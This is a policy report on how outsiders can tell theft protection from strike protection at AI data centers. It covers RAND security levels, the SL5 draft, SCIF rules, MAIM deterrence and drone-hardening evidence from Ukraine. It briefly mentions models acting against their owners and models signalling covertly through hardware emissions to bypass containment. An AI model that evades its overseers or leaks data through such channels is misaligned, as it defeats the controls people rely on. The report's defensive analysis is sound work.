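# How to tell protection against theft from protection against attack at AI data centers

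## The two kinds of protection and why rivals want to tell them apart

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Its most expensive contents are specialized chips, which sit in racks inside large server halls and work together by the thousand on a single job. The equipment that powers and cools them surrounds the halls. A substation and transformers bring in power from the grid, and batteries and diesel generators usually stand by in case the grid fails. Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, so a site that draws 100 megawatts has to shed about 100 megawatts of heat. The heat-rejection equipment (chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers) mostly stands outdoors, on the roof or in a yard beside the hall.

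A data center also holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), explained that weights are attractive to steal because they embody the data, research and computing that went into a model, all of which a thief can then skip. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. By comparison, running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The weights of the leading models already took up terabytes, which is a lot to smuggle out over a monitored network but fits on a few portable drives. AI companies have sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI, expected companies to increasingly confine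 weights to data centers, so that a thief would have to reach a data center to steal them.

Thieves may also want research secrets or chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats research secrets as a separate target because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away. Much of that theft would happen in offices rather than data centers. Chips are small, expensive and, where export controls apply, hard to buy legally.

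Someone who attacks a data center with drones or missiles wants to stop its work, which may be a training run that takes weeks or months or a service that other people depend on. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes continuity of compute as a national security priority because interruptions inside data centers can put vital national functions at risk. The attacker does not need to get near the weights, because chips that lose their cooling have to shut down within minutes, even behind thick walls.

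### Three purposes

Theft protection means measures that stop intruders, insiders or eavesdroppers from taking model weights, research secrets or hardware. Strike protection means measures that keep a site or its work going after an attack by drones, missiles or bombs. Structural strike protection, such as a thick concrete roof, is usually called hardening. Much of what an observer sees at any large site serves neither purpose. Owners buy spare equipment and strong construction for ordinary reliability, to avoid outages, storm damage or code violations.

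A site can have theft protection, strike protection, both or neither, so calling it "secure" is ambiguous. A hall with vetted staff, shielded rooms and a plain sheet-metal roof is protected only against theft, while a bunker where any contractor can walk up to a rack with a USB stick is protected only against strikes.

The two aims can conflict. RAND advises AI companies to keep weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, since every less secure copy gives thieves another way in. Someone who worries about missiles wants a distant second copy and people there who can start it up. RAND's strictest recommendations also put security above availability, and forbid engineers to connect an outside device to an isolated network even to debug a critical fault. An owner who mainly wanted to keep working through an attack would find that rule hard to accept.

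A yes-or-no answer needs a threshold. Every commercial data center has locks, cameras and some guards, and most have generators, so "yes" is informative only if it means the owner has gone beyond standard commercial practice. The threshold is partly a matter of judgment, and it will move as commercial practice changes.

### RAND's five security levels

There is a common scale for theft protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

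| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should be able to thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
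| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The lowest levels are close to ordinary commercial practice. For physical security, SL1 requires no more than a cloud provider's data center, and SL2 adds guards, restricted entry and a visitor log. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as covering a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand such operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies, though a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since appeared.

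The scale measures only resistance to theft. RAND deliberately left out attacks on a model's integrity or availability, so the scale doesn't cover a missile strike that destroys the data hall. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes an armed break-in and even a military takeover, but only as means of stealing the weights. A site might therefore meet SL5 with no protection against strikes, or fail SL2 despite being in a bunker.

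### Deterrence by sabotage

The difference between the two kinds of protection matters to states, as well as to security managers and insurers, because states have reasons to watch, and perhaps attack, each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses those reasons to build a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state. Rivals who foresee this would rather sabotage the state's project than wait for it to succeed, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to seek that control.

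The sabotage they have in mind escalates from covert interference with training runs to physical destruction, and possible targets include power plants and cooling systems. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the forecast as cyberattacks on foreign data centers or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

Such a threat deters only while the data centers remain vulnerable to attack. A state could respond by burying them, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider slow and costly. They also want states to reach formal understandings not to build such fortifications. In their scheme, strike protection is a problem because a state that could withstand sabotage could pursue dominance without interference.

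Their advice on theft is different. They want AI projects to be secure against terrorists and insiders, who could steal a dangerous model and misuse it, but they do not ask for security against superpowers. Hendrycks's commentary on the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), prioritizes SL3 or SL4 over SL5. These levels, from RAND's scale, match the advice only loosely. SL3 fits terrorists and insiders well, but SL4 means holding off most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which is much more than keeping out terrorists.

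One reason to stop short of SL5, apart from the cost, comes from a defender of MAIM who replied beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The defender suggests that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a kind of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The reply also lists projects that are hard to spy on or steal from, alongside hardened infrastructure, as developments that could erode the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on. If that is right, theft protection good enough to keep out a superpower would also unsettle the balance, even though it would leave the buildings as exposed to attack as before.

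In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics and return to the subject of hardening, advising states to avoid it "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". They write that if a rival hardens its AI development, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could consider further steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja make that last claim about a rival that has already dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation and carried on through earlier, milder acts of sabotage. They treat the whole sequence, which ends with hardening, as proof of hostile intent. Their argument doesn't imply that a concrete roof seen from orbit is proof by itself, so quoting only the second half of the claim would badly misrepresent it.

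### The case against MAIM

Critics doubt that states can see enough of each other's progress for this to work. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch but may be poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. New algorithms and model designs can matter as much and are much harder to observe. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025 and needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. It advances in small steps, so it is unclear which one should trigger a response, and some of it might happen in underground or otherwise hidden data centers.

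In an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argued that if nobody can tell when the critical moment has come, each side will watch the other with near paranoia. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race to superintelligence itself and would exist even if no one adopted MAIM. They also propose a red line, AI research that runs without humans, and argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, as it does for cyberattacks on the US power grid. The first point seems fair, but it does not make a rival's progress any easier to monitor. Poor visibility may also make the study of buildings matter more. Buildings are easier to see than algorithms, and a government that cannot measure a rival's progress will be tempted to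 rely on what it can see, including how the rival protects its sites.

A second line of criticism is that a state may harden its data centers only because it fears attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks hardening would make the transition to superintelligence safer. The paper recommends that the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and add redundancy, so that no one could hope to cripple it with a first strike. The model is the Cold War, when Mazarr thinks peace held because neither side could disarm the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also expect a more resilient AI sector to deter conflict. Wildeford and Delaney describe hardening as one part of a possible American response to MAIM called deterrence by denial,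 which means persuading an attacker that the attack would probably fail. They call the overall strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Owners also have reasons to protect a site that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Data centers came under attack in 2026, and *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread them out geographically and to stop treating their defense as only a cybersecurity problem. An owner who follows that advice may be worried about the next regional war and the safety of customers' bank records.

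A government that took Mazarr's advice would, out of fear, build much of what Hendrycks and Khoja warn against. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defenses look to another like preparation for aggression, and the other state responds in kind. It is hard to settle which side is right about stability, since no crisis has tested either view. Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and a rival that believes in MAIM will react to a hardened site whether or not MAIM is sound. For someone looking at the site, strike protection is decent evidence that the owner fears a strike, but much weaker evidence of what the owner plans to do with the computers.

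### The question for an outside observer

A state that relies on the threat of sabotage needs to know whether a rival's data center is protected against attack, because that protection could make the threat ineffective. A state that relies on resilience needs rivals to recognize that its own data centers are protected against attack, because protection they don't notice won't deter them. Both therefore depend on whether an outsider with satellite images, procurement records and construction data, but no access to the site, can tell protection against theft from protection against attack, and on how often that outsider would be wrong.

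The outsider can make either mistake, seeing protection against attack where there is none or missing it where it exists. Arnold gives a country-level example of the first, a false positive, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. At a single site, a false positive would be mistaking the thick walls of a secure room, or a roof that meets a hurricane code, for armor against missiles. A false negative would be mistaking real hardening for good commercial construction. Under MAIM, a false positive could lead a rival to sabotage a site whose owner only wanted to keep thieves out, and a false negative could leave a government confident that it can still stop a project when it no longer can.

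## Identify features that stop intruders, insiders and eavesdroppers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is one of the fullest public descriptions of a theft-resistant data center. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists, published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026 after working with AI labs, government partners and security experts. The draft concentrates on construction, hardware and other measures with long lead times, because owners have to start on these before they need them.

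SL5 is meant to withstand state operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and access that their state has developed over decades. It is intended mainly for a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research and whose models may be worth more for developing the next model than for serving customers.

The drafters list six ways in: insiders, tampered supplies, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels (unintended leaks such as radio emissions) and malicious inputs. The list omits drones and missiles, which is a little surprising because the drafters count availability among their goals and note that a state might want to stop a rival from acquiring such models.

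For the building itself, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. These are the rooms and buildings where agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence. An AI company would follow only some of the rules, depending on whether it wants to protect against theft of model weights and cryptographic keys alone, or also against sabotage, theft of research ideas and "autonomy threats", meaning models that act against their owners. The draft does not list which rules apply in each case.

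The word "sabotage" could mislead an observer into expecting protection against strikes. ICD 705 is meant to protect secrets, so its rules cover unauthorized entry, overhearing and electronic leaks. Ceilings have to be as hard to break through as the walls, but they don't have to stop a bomb. A company that adopts the fuller subset may well be worried about an insider or intruder corrupting its systems, but it would still have no strike protection.

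A government official accredits a real SCIF, whereas under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. The draft says it is unclear whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification also means that there may be no government accreditation for an outsider to look for.

### Fences, gates and guards

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where people or machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. The fence, the gate and the building's front door all lie outside the Red Zones. Under the SCIF rules, their purpose is "security in depth", which means making it more likely that guards detect an intruder before he reaches the protected room.

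A fence with sensors and a guarded gate keep out trespassers and ordinary thieves, and they slow down a professional team. They do very little to stop an employee with a valid badge, and nothing to stop a hacker.

A SCIF does not need a fence. Inside the United States, any one of several arrangements counts as security in depth, including a fenced compound with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls, or alarmed offices around the SCIF. Either of the last two can look like an ordinary office building from the street.

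Security in depth also lets the owner follow looser rules elsewhere. The strictest domestic requirements apply to "open storage", where people leave secrets outside safes. An open storage room normally needs reinforced walls and guards who can respond to an alarm within five minutes, but if the site has security in depth, the room can have standard walls and the guards can take fifteen minutes. A site with a good fence can therefore have weaker walls inside, though an observer might assume the opposite.

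It's unclear which storage rule suits a hall of AI servers, but open storage seems the closer match because a running server can't be locked in a safe overnight. If so, the owner may need guards on site or very close by. A guardhouse is one of the few theft-protection features that a satellite could see, but ordinary commercial sites have them too.

The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, advises companies to involve security staff in choosing a site before buying land or signing a lease. It says these staff should consider threats, current and future neighbors, and whether the site can meet physical security standards without excessive extra measures. An owner who follows this advice may end up with a deep setback and a well-designed entrance for purely commercial reasons.

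### Doors, walls and alarms

Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, often called a mantrap. The second door stays locked until the first has closed and the system has checked who is inside. Sensors detect whether a second person has entered the vestibule. The mantrap stops tailgating, in which an intruder follows an authorized person through a door, and makes it harder for staff to share credentials.

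The draft asks for multi-factor authentication at these doors. An automated system in a SCIF has to check two of a badge, a PIN and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. It must not admit the wrong person more than once in 10,000 attempts. The vestibules are normally inside the building, where outsiders cannot see them, and many commercial data centers have similar ones. Floor plans and orders for interlocking doors would reveal the vestibules but would not show that a site goes beyond commercial practice.

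The suggested standard wall for a SCIF is three layers of five-eighths-inch plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening fill. Sturdier versions add steel mesh or half-inch plywood to slow down anyone cutting through. An existing brick or concrete wall can also qualify. The important requirement is that the walls, floor and ceiling form an enclosure with no gaps. A permit showing that a data center contains SCIF space is therefore not evidence that the data center could survive an explosion.

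A major purpose of the wall is to stop eavesdropping. The draft specifies one of two grades of soundproofing. With the lower grade, a person outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, while the higher grade makes even loud singing or brass music faint or inaudible.

Soundproofing protects conversations, so it matters more for research secrets than for weights, and more in a researcher's office than in a server hall. RAND has identified 44 ways to steal such secrets, so soundproofing alone would not be enough. The SL5 network can extend to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco. Those offices must meet the same requirements as the data center, so some of a company's strongest theft protection may be on one floor of a city office block.

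Red Zones may have windows only where safety codes require them, and those windows must be shielded and non-opening. A lack of windows tells an observer little, because server halls rarely have them anyway. In a SCIF, most openings larger than 96 square inches, such as those for ducts, need steel bars, mesh or closely spaced baffles. A server hall needs far more cooling than an office, so it is likely to have many more openings to protect. The bars would sit within the duct or wall, out of sight. The drafters suspect that AI data centers will need an updated ICD 705 or special additions to it.

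Alarms inside the Red Zone detect anyone who gets past the doors or stays behind after hours. Sensors cover each entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside. SCIF rules require nearly all of these sensors to be inside the protected room. The draft bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones because they could leak what they record. The most sensitive rooms may therefore have fewer cameras than an ordinary data hall, so a camera count would be a poor measure of security.

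Locks are better documented. The main door of a SCIF needs a combination lock and a deadbolt that meet federal specifications, and a purchase order or door schedule would normally include the specification numbers. A commercial buyer would have little reason to ask for locks that meet these specifications.

### Shielded rooms, racks and cables

Computers give off weak radio signals, and the power they draw fluctuates slightly. A well-equipped eavesdropper may be able to recover secrets from either without entering the building. TEMPEST is the US government's name for standards that guard against such leaks. The draft requires Red Zones to have radio-frequency shielding to hold signals in and dedicated power conditioning to hide patterns in electricity use. It also forbids wireless devices.

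In one suggested design for a SCIF wall, the shielding is a sheet of foil between the plywood and the plasterboard, so a visitor to the finished room could not see it.

Servers that process the most sensitive models need shielded racks as a second layer of protection inside the shielded room. These metal enclosures must reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The racks still work if the room's shielding fails, and they block messages that an AI model might learn to send by varying the emissions of its own hardware. The drafters have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels or whether less would be enough.

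Shielding is probably the physical measure that best distinguishes a theft-resistant site from a commercial one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions. An owner who buys shielded enclosures has therefore gone well beyond normal practice, but may have bought them to protect against an electromagnetic pulse, which the same metal weakens.

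The absence of shielding is harder to interpret. In a SCIF, specialists can decide that shielding is unnecessary if signals are weak enough at the edge of the area the owner controls. Signals weaken with distance, so a site with wide grounds might need less shielding than a cramped one.

Cables that leave a Red Zone need their own protection. A protected distribution system runs them through hardened conduit with alarms, so that nobody can tap them unnoticed. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for all traffic from the systems that hold the weights, encrypted or not. An open trench between two buildings is visible but isn't evidence of such a system, because every data center campus has trenches for power and fiber. A contractor's drawings or an order for alarmed conduit would show that the cables are protected.

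Links between distant sites need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. Even this may not hold off the strongest states.

### Vaults and keys

Owners need somewhere to keep backup media, and sometimes the keys that unlock encrypted weights. The strongest storage in the SCIF rules is a vault. Its walls, floor and ceiling are reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick, with steel bars every six inches. Where concrete is impractical, the vault can be lined with quarter-inch steel plate instead. Owners can also buy approved vaults in prefabricated sections. The concrete or steel slows an intruder with tools, and a lone insider who lacks the combination.

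A vault this size fits inside an ordinary building and does not change its exterior. The vault door, which must meet a government standard, is the item most likely to appear in purchasing records.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the encrypted media that carry large transfers between sites, but does not specifically mention a vault. It also calls for the most important keys to be kept inside the AI chips, in a dedicated component that the host computer cannot read. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key gains very little, so that component may be more valuable to an AI company than any vault on the site.

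### Rules for people and limits on data

A trusted employee can pass through every barrier described so far. The draft's main safeguard against this is a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one clearance lower, needs a continuous escort from someone with the top clearance, and the company logs what the escorted person does.

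Important commands also need approval from two people, so an insider would need an accomplice. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can act alone.

The drafters rely on the rule partly because they distrust private vetting. A company can ask staff to fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, interview their references and rescreen those with the top clearance every 13 months. But it cannot search government files, and the drafters leave open whether vetting at this level will need the government's help. Vetting doesn't change the building, though job advertisements and contracts with screening firms might mention it.

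The strictest rules apply inside Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave stays within one facility and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers cannot write or test code inside it.

Each enclave also has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the link. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a fast but unremarkable connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. These speeds are only illustrative, because the drafters have not yet set thresholds. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft in progress, but only if the weights are much larger than the data that must leave for legitimate reasons.

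The chips also need protection because they have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, which gives a thief a chance to read them. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected area inside the hardware. Irregular, an AI security company, explains that the model works there on unencrypted data that nothing outside can see, and that the hardware can prove cryptographically which code it is running. Current products do not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their isolation, and commercial designs generally do not try to resist physical attack. A purchasing record would show that a company bought Blackwell chips, but not whether it had turned on confidential computing.

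### RAND's inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a simpler kind of site that only runs models that are already trained (inference). RAND presents it as a purpose-built SL5 facility that owners could build today with proven technology. This job is much narrower than the one RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the rules for passing data between parts. They also leave out every feature the site doesn't need.

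RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as trade-offs. It recommends sites with these constraints for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that the constraints rule out many other uses. The SL5 Task Force, which is working toward 2028 or 2029, has a harder problem because it wants researchers to be able to train models and run experiments, which means new code and frequent changes.

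Despite this, both plans rely on hardware limits that a hacker cannot remove by taking over the software. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and RAND's plan limits the direction in which data can flow. Neither limit affects the outside of the building.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices when they designed a data center to withstand a nation-state. Comer works at RAND, but it is unclear from the slides whether this is the same design. Comer and Young chose fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible, and accepted that the system would be available only intermittently. They saw limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

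A site like that could look modest. It might have a small parking lot and little delivery traffic. It might also have fewer generators than a commercial site, because its users can tolerate interruptions. An observer who associates security with guards and heavy equipment could easily underestimate its security.

### What an outsider can learn

The SL5 draft covers network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Only the physical measures have much to do with the building, and most of those are indoors. Measures against insiders and eavesdroppers are nearly all indoor, electronic or procedural. Neither a visible fence nor a plain exterior is therefore good evidence of how secure a data center is inside.

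A site's resistance to theft can also change while the building stays the same. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company could build shielded rooms now and add escort rules and data limits later. Even an accurate inventory of the construction would show how secure the site could become, which may be quite different from how securely it operates today.

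Construction is probably the best time to look. When the US government builds a SCIF abroad, it requires guards and badges at the site and keeps building materials locked up and supervised so that nobody can plant a listening device in them. Some of these measures might be visible from outside. The rules are looser inside the United States, and the SL5 draft does not specify how much of this a private company should copy.

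Records could help more, because several of these products have distinctive specifications. But private companies rarely have to publish what they buy, and they have no single standard to cite. A tender might cite ICD 705, the SL5 draft, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or no standard. NIST's initial draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), builds on security for high-performance computing. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

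Sites with the full set of measures are probably still rare. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that data centers now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the SL5 team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading labs. An observer with no other information should assume that a large AI site falls short of SL5, even if its fence looks strong.

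In the table below, a record trace is something a buyer, contractor or employer would normally write down, whether or not an outsider can obtain it.

| Feature | Threat stopped | External trace | Record trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and perimeter sensors | Trespassers and ordinary thieves; delays professionals | Clear, but common at commercial sites | Site plans, fencing and sensor orders |
| Guarded gate | Unauthorized people and vehicles | Clear, but common at commercial sites | Guard contracts, site plans |
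| Entry vestibule | Tailgating and shared credentials | Usually none | Floor plans, orders for interlocking doors |
| SCIF-grade walls and doors | Break-ins and overhearing | None once complete; possibly some during construction | Wall details, locks to federal specifications |
| Indoor alarms | Intruders who get past the doors | None | Alarm contracts and certificates |
| Shielded room | Eavesdropping on radio emissions and power use | None once complete | Shielding and power-conditioning specifications |
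| Shielded racks | The same, plus covert signals from a model | None | Orders that specify attenuation in decibels |
| Vault for keys and media | Intruders with tools; lone insiders | None | Vault door or modular vault order |
| Protected cable runs | Wiretapping between rooms or buildings | Trenches during construction, which look ordinary | Conduit drawings, alarmed conduit orders |
| Two-person rule and vetting | Lone insiders | None | Job advertisements, screening contracts, internal logs |
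| Outbound data limits and data diodes | Bulk copying of weights over a network | None | Network designs, specialist hardware orders |
| Security features in AI chips | Theft through a compromised host computer | None | Chip orders, which do not show whether the features are on |

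## Identify features that help a site survive drones, missiles and bombs

A data center could have every feature in that table and still stop working after a single drone strike. In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. The National (2026) quoted AWS as saying that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that in some cases the water used to put out the fires caused more damage.

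AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that should not fail together, so that a customer with copies in two zones can lose one zone and still have its data. In September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, described the Bahrain region as effectively offline. The damage there had spread across several zones and, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Most customers had recovered by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions.

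In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three Russian data centers in four days. The three sites, all owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Those in Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and the one in Kaluga lost part of its infrastructure (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). President Zelensky called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, at least six of which were damaged in late September.

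After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites. After the third, it advised cloud customers not to rely solely on switching between parts of its cloud and to consider other recovery plans. Repairs will probably be slow. An industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) thought replacement equipment could take six months to arrive.

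These cases suggest roughly what strike protection has to preserve. The hall has to stay standing and dry, and the chips need power and cooling, though AWS did not mention cooling in its March statement. The site also has to stay connected to the outside. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks put Yandex's connectivity at about 70 percent of normal after the first attack. Finally, the owner needs copies of the data, and some spare equipment, where the same attack can't reach them. In Bahrain and Russia, spare capacity in the same cloud was not enough once the damage had spread to several sites.

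Armoring a whole site is difficult because of its size. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* puts the historical average for a data center at about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square meters), and AI sites can be far larger. The original plan for one campus in the UAE covered ten square miles. Owners may therefore start with the outdoor equipment. Some Russian operators are already upgrading the defenses around this equipment, according to The Insider.

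The best public evidence on what works comes from Ukraine's power grid, where engineers have built several kinds of protection and Russia has repeatedly attacked them. The comparison with data centers is imperfect because a data center's coolers are harder to enclose than a transformer. A transformer can sit inside a concrete box because it is compact and loses very little of the power passing through it as heat, while the coolers cover a large yard and need constant airflow.

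### Nets, screens and fragment walls

Small drones require the lightest protection. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a short guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, recommends netting or tensioned cables above power equipment and entrances, and mesh or fishing line in some places. The task force argues that modest obstacles can deter someone with a cheap consumer drone or force the pilot to fly a riskier route, and it does not expect owners to enclose a whole site.

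A net can tangle a drone's propellers or set off its warhead some distance from the equipment. TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* describes a Russian attack drone caught in a net over a Ukrainian supply route. Long-range attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed are much heavier, and light netting is unlikely to stop one. A cage of steel mesh or cable might make it explode early, but blast and fragments can still pass through the gaps.

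Air passes through the gaps in the mesh, so a cage is one of the few kinds of overhead cover that can go directly above cooling equipment. During construction, an observer would see poles or a steel frame rise over machinery that normally stands in the open. The mesh goes on last and may be hard to see from above. The work might take only days or weeks, so an observer could easily miss it.

The task force also recommends hiding equipment, and its guide includes a photograph of a tent over a data center's backup generators. A tent may keep a pilot who steers by camera from finding the generators, but it offers no physical protection and doesn't help against a drone or missile that flies to coordinates chosen in advance.

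A weapon that misses still throws out metal fragments and a blast wave, and the usual protection is a thick wall. Ukraine's first level of protection for substations uses large sandbags and gabions, which are wire baskets filled with stones or earth. In Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*, the head of the grid operator Ukrenergo described these walls as simple protection against an indirect hit by a missile or Shahed drone. The walls have no roof, so they don't protect equipment from a weapon that lands on top of it.

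The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukraine fortifies its energy facilities from Russian missile and drone strikes* describes walls up to 20 meters high and 2 meters thick. It reports that debris damage to substations fell by nearly 60 percent after the early measures were installed. Changes in Russian tactics may explain part of the drop, but the result is impressive for such cheap materials.

Fragment walls are easy to recognize while workers are building them. Loaders fill the bags or baskets on site, and workers stack them in rows around the equipment, with a gap for access and air. Concrete panels do the same job and look tidier. At a data center, the walls are likely to surround transformers, generators and chillers.

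### Concrete shelters

Protection against direct hits needs a roof. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), from the news outlet Business Censor, describes two further levels of protection that Ukraine defined for its substations in 2023. Level II is a reinforced-concrete shelter around a large transformer, designed to withstand attack drones. Level III is a much bigger permanent structure that should survive a direct hit by some missiles.

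Level II seems to work. A parliamentary commission found only one recorded case of a missile penetrating a finished shelter and destroying the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost at sites with unfinished shelters. Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* quotes the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that the shelters had survived repeated drone hits and some missile strikes. Officials have an interest in praising what they paid for, but the commission reached a similar view despite being very critical of the spending.

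There is no comparable evidence for Level III. The state's Level III contracts cost about five times as much as the same number of Level II contracts, and foreign partners did not want to pay for all the sites before anyone had tested the technology. By October 2025, builders had finished none of the Level III sites, and work had stopped.

Even Level II protects only selected equipment. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so Ukraine shelters the transformers that are most valuable and hardest to replace. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias (roughly $3 million) to protect each one. It has since begun sheltering the main control equipment.

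Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of Ukraine's Restoration Agency, estimated that doing the same for a large thermal power plant would take five years and require a structure like the sarcophagus over the Chornobyl reactor. He called the idea unrealistic. His agency would instead protect parts of a plant, so that it could keep running at reduced output after a strike.

An owner can protect a transformer by putting a box around it, but the valuable contents of a large data hall, like those of a power plant, fill the building. Owners are therefore more likely to start by building concrete shelters over transformers and switchgear than by armoring the hall. These shelters would help keep the power on, but the chips would still be under an ordinary roof.

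An owner who wanted to armor the hall would need a thick reinforced-concrete roof, with walls and columns strong enough to carry it. Many commercial halls have a light steel roof instead. The difference is clearest during construction, when dense steel reinforcement and heavy formwork are visible and concrete trucks arrive repeatedly. Once the builders have waterproofed the roof and put equipment on top, it may look like any other. A shelter in the yard is easier to identify because it encloses machinery that most owners leave outside.

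Armies also have portable protective structures. The US Army Corps of Engineers has upgraded a modular family of them, including one with overhead cover, to protect better against drones. An owner or government with access to such kits could add cover to an existing site with little construction.

Concrete cannot stop every weapon. Kenneth Wilsbach, now the US Air Force's chief of staff, once said that Iraq's hardened aircraft shelters had not stood up to 2,000-pound bombs, according to TWZ. Such shelters are harder to destroy with fewer or smaller weapons. Even a light shelter can help against missiles that scatter small bomblets over a wide area, because these mostly destroy equipment in the open.

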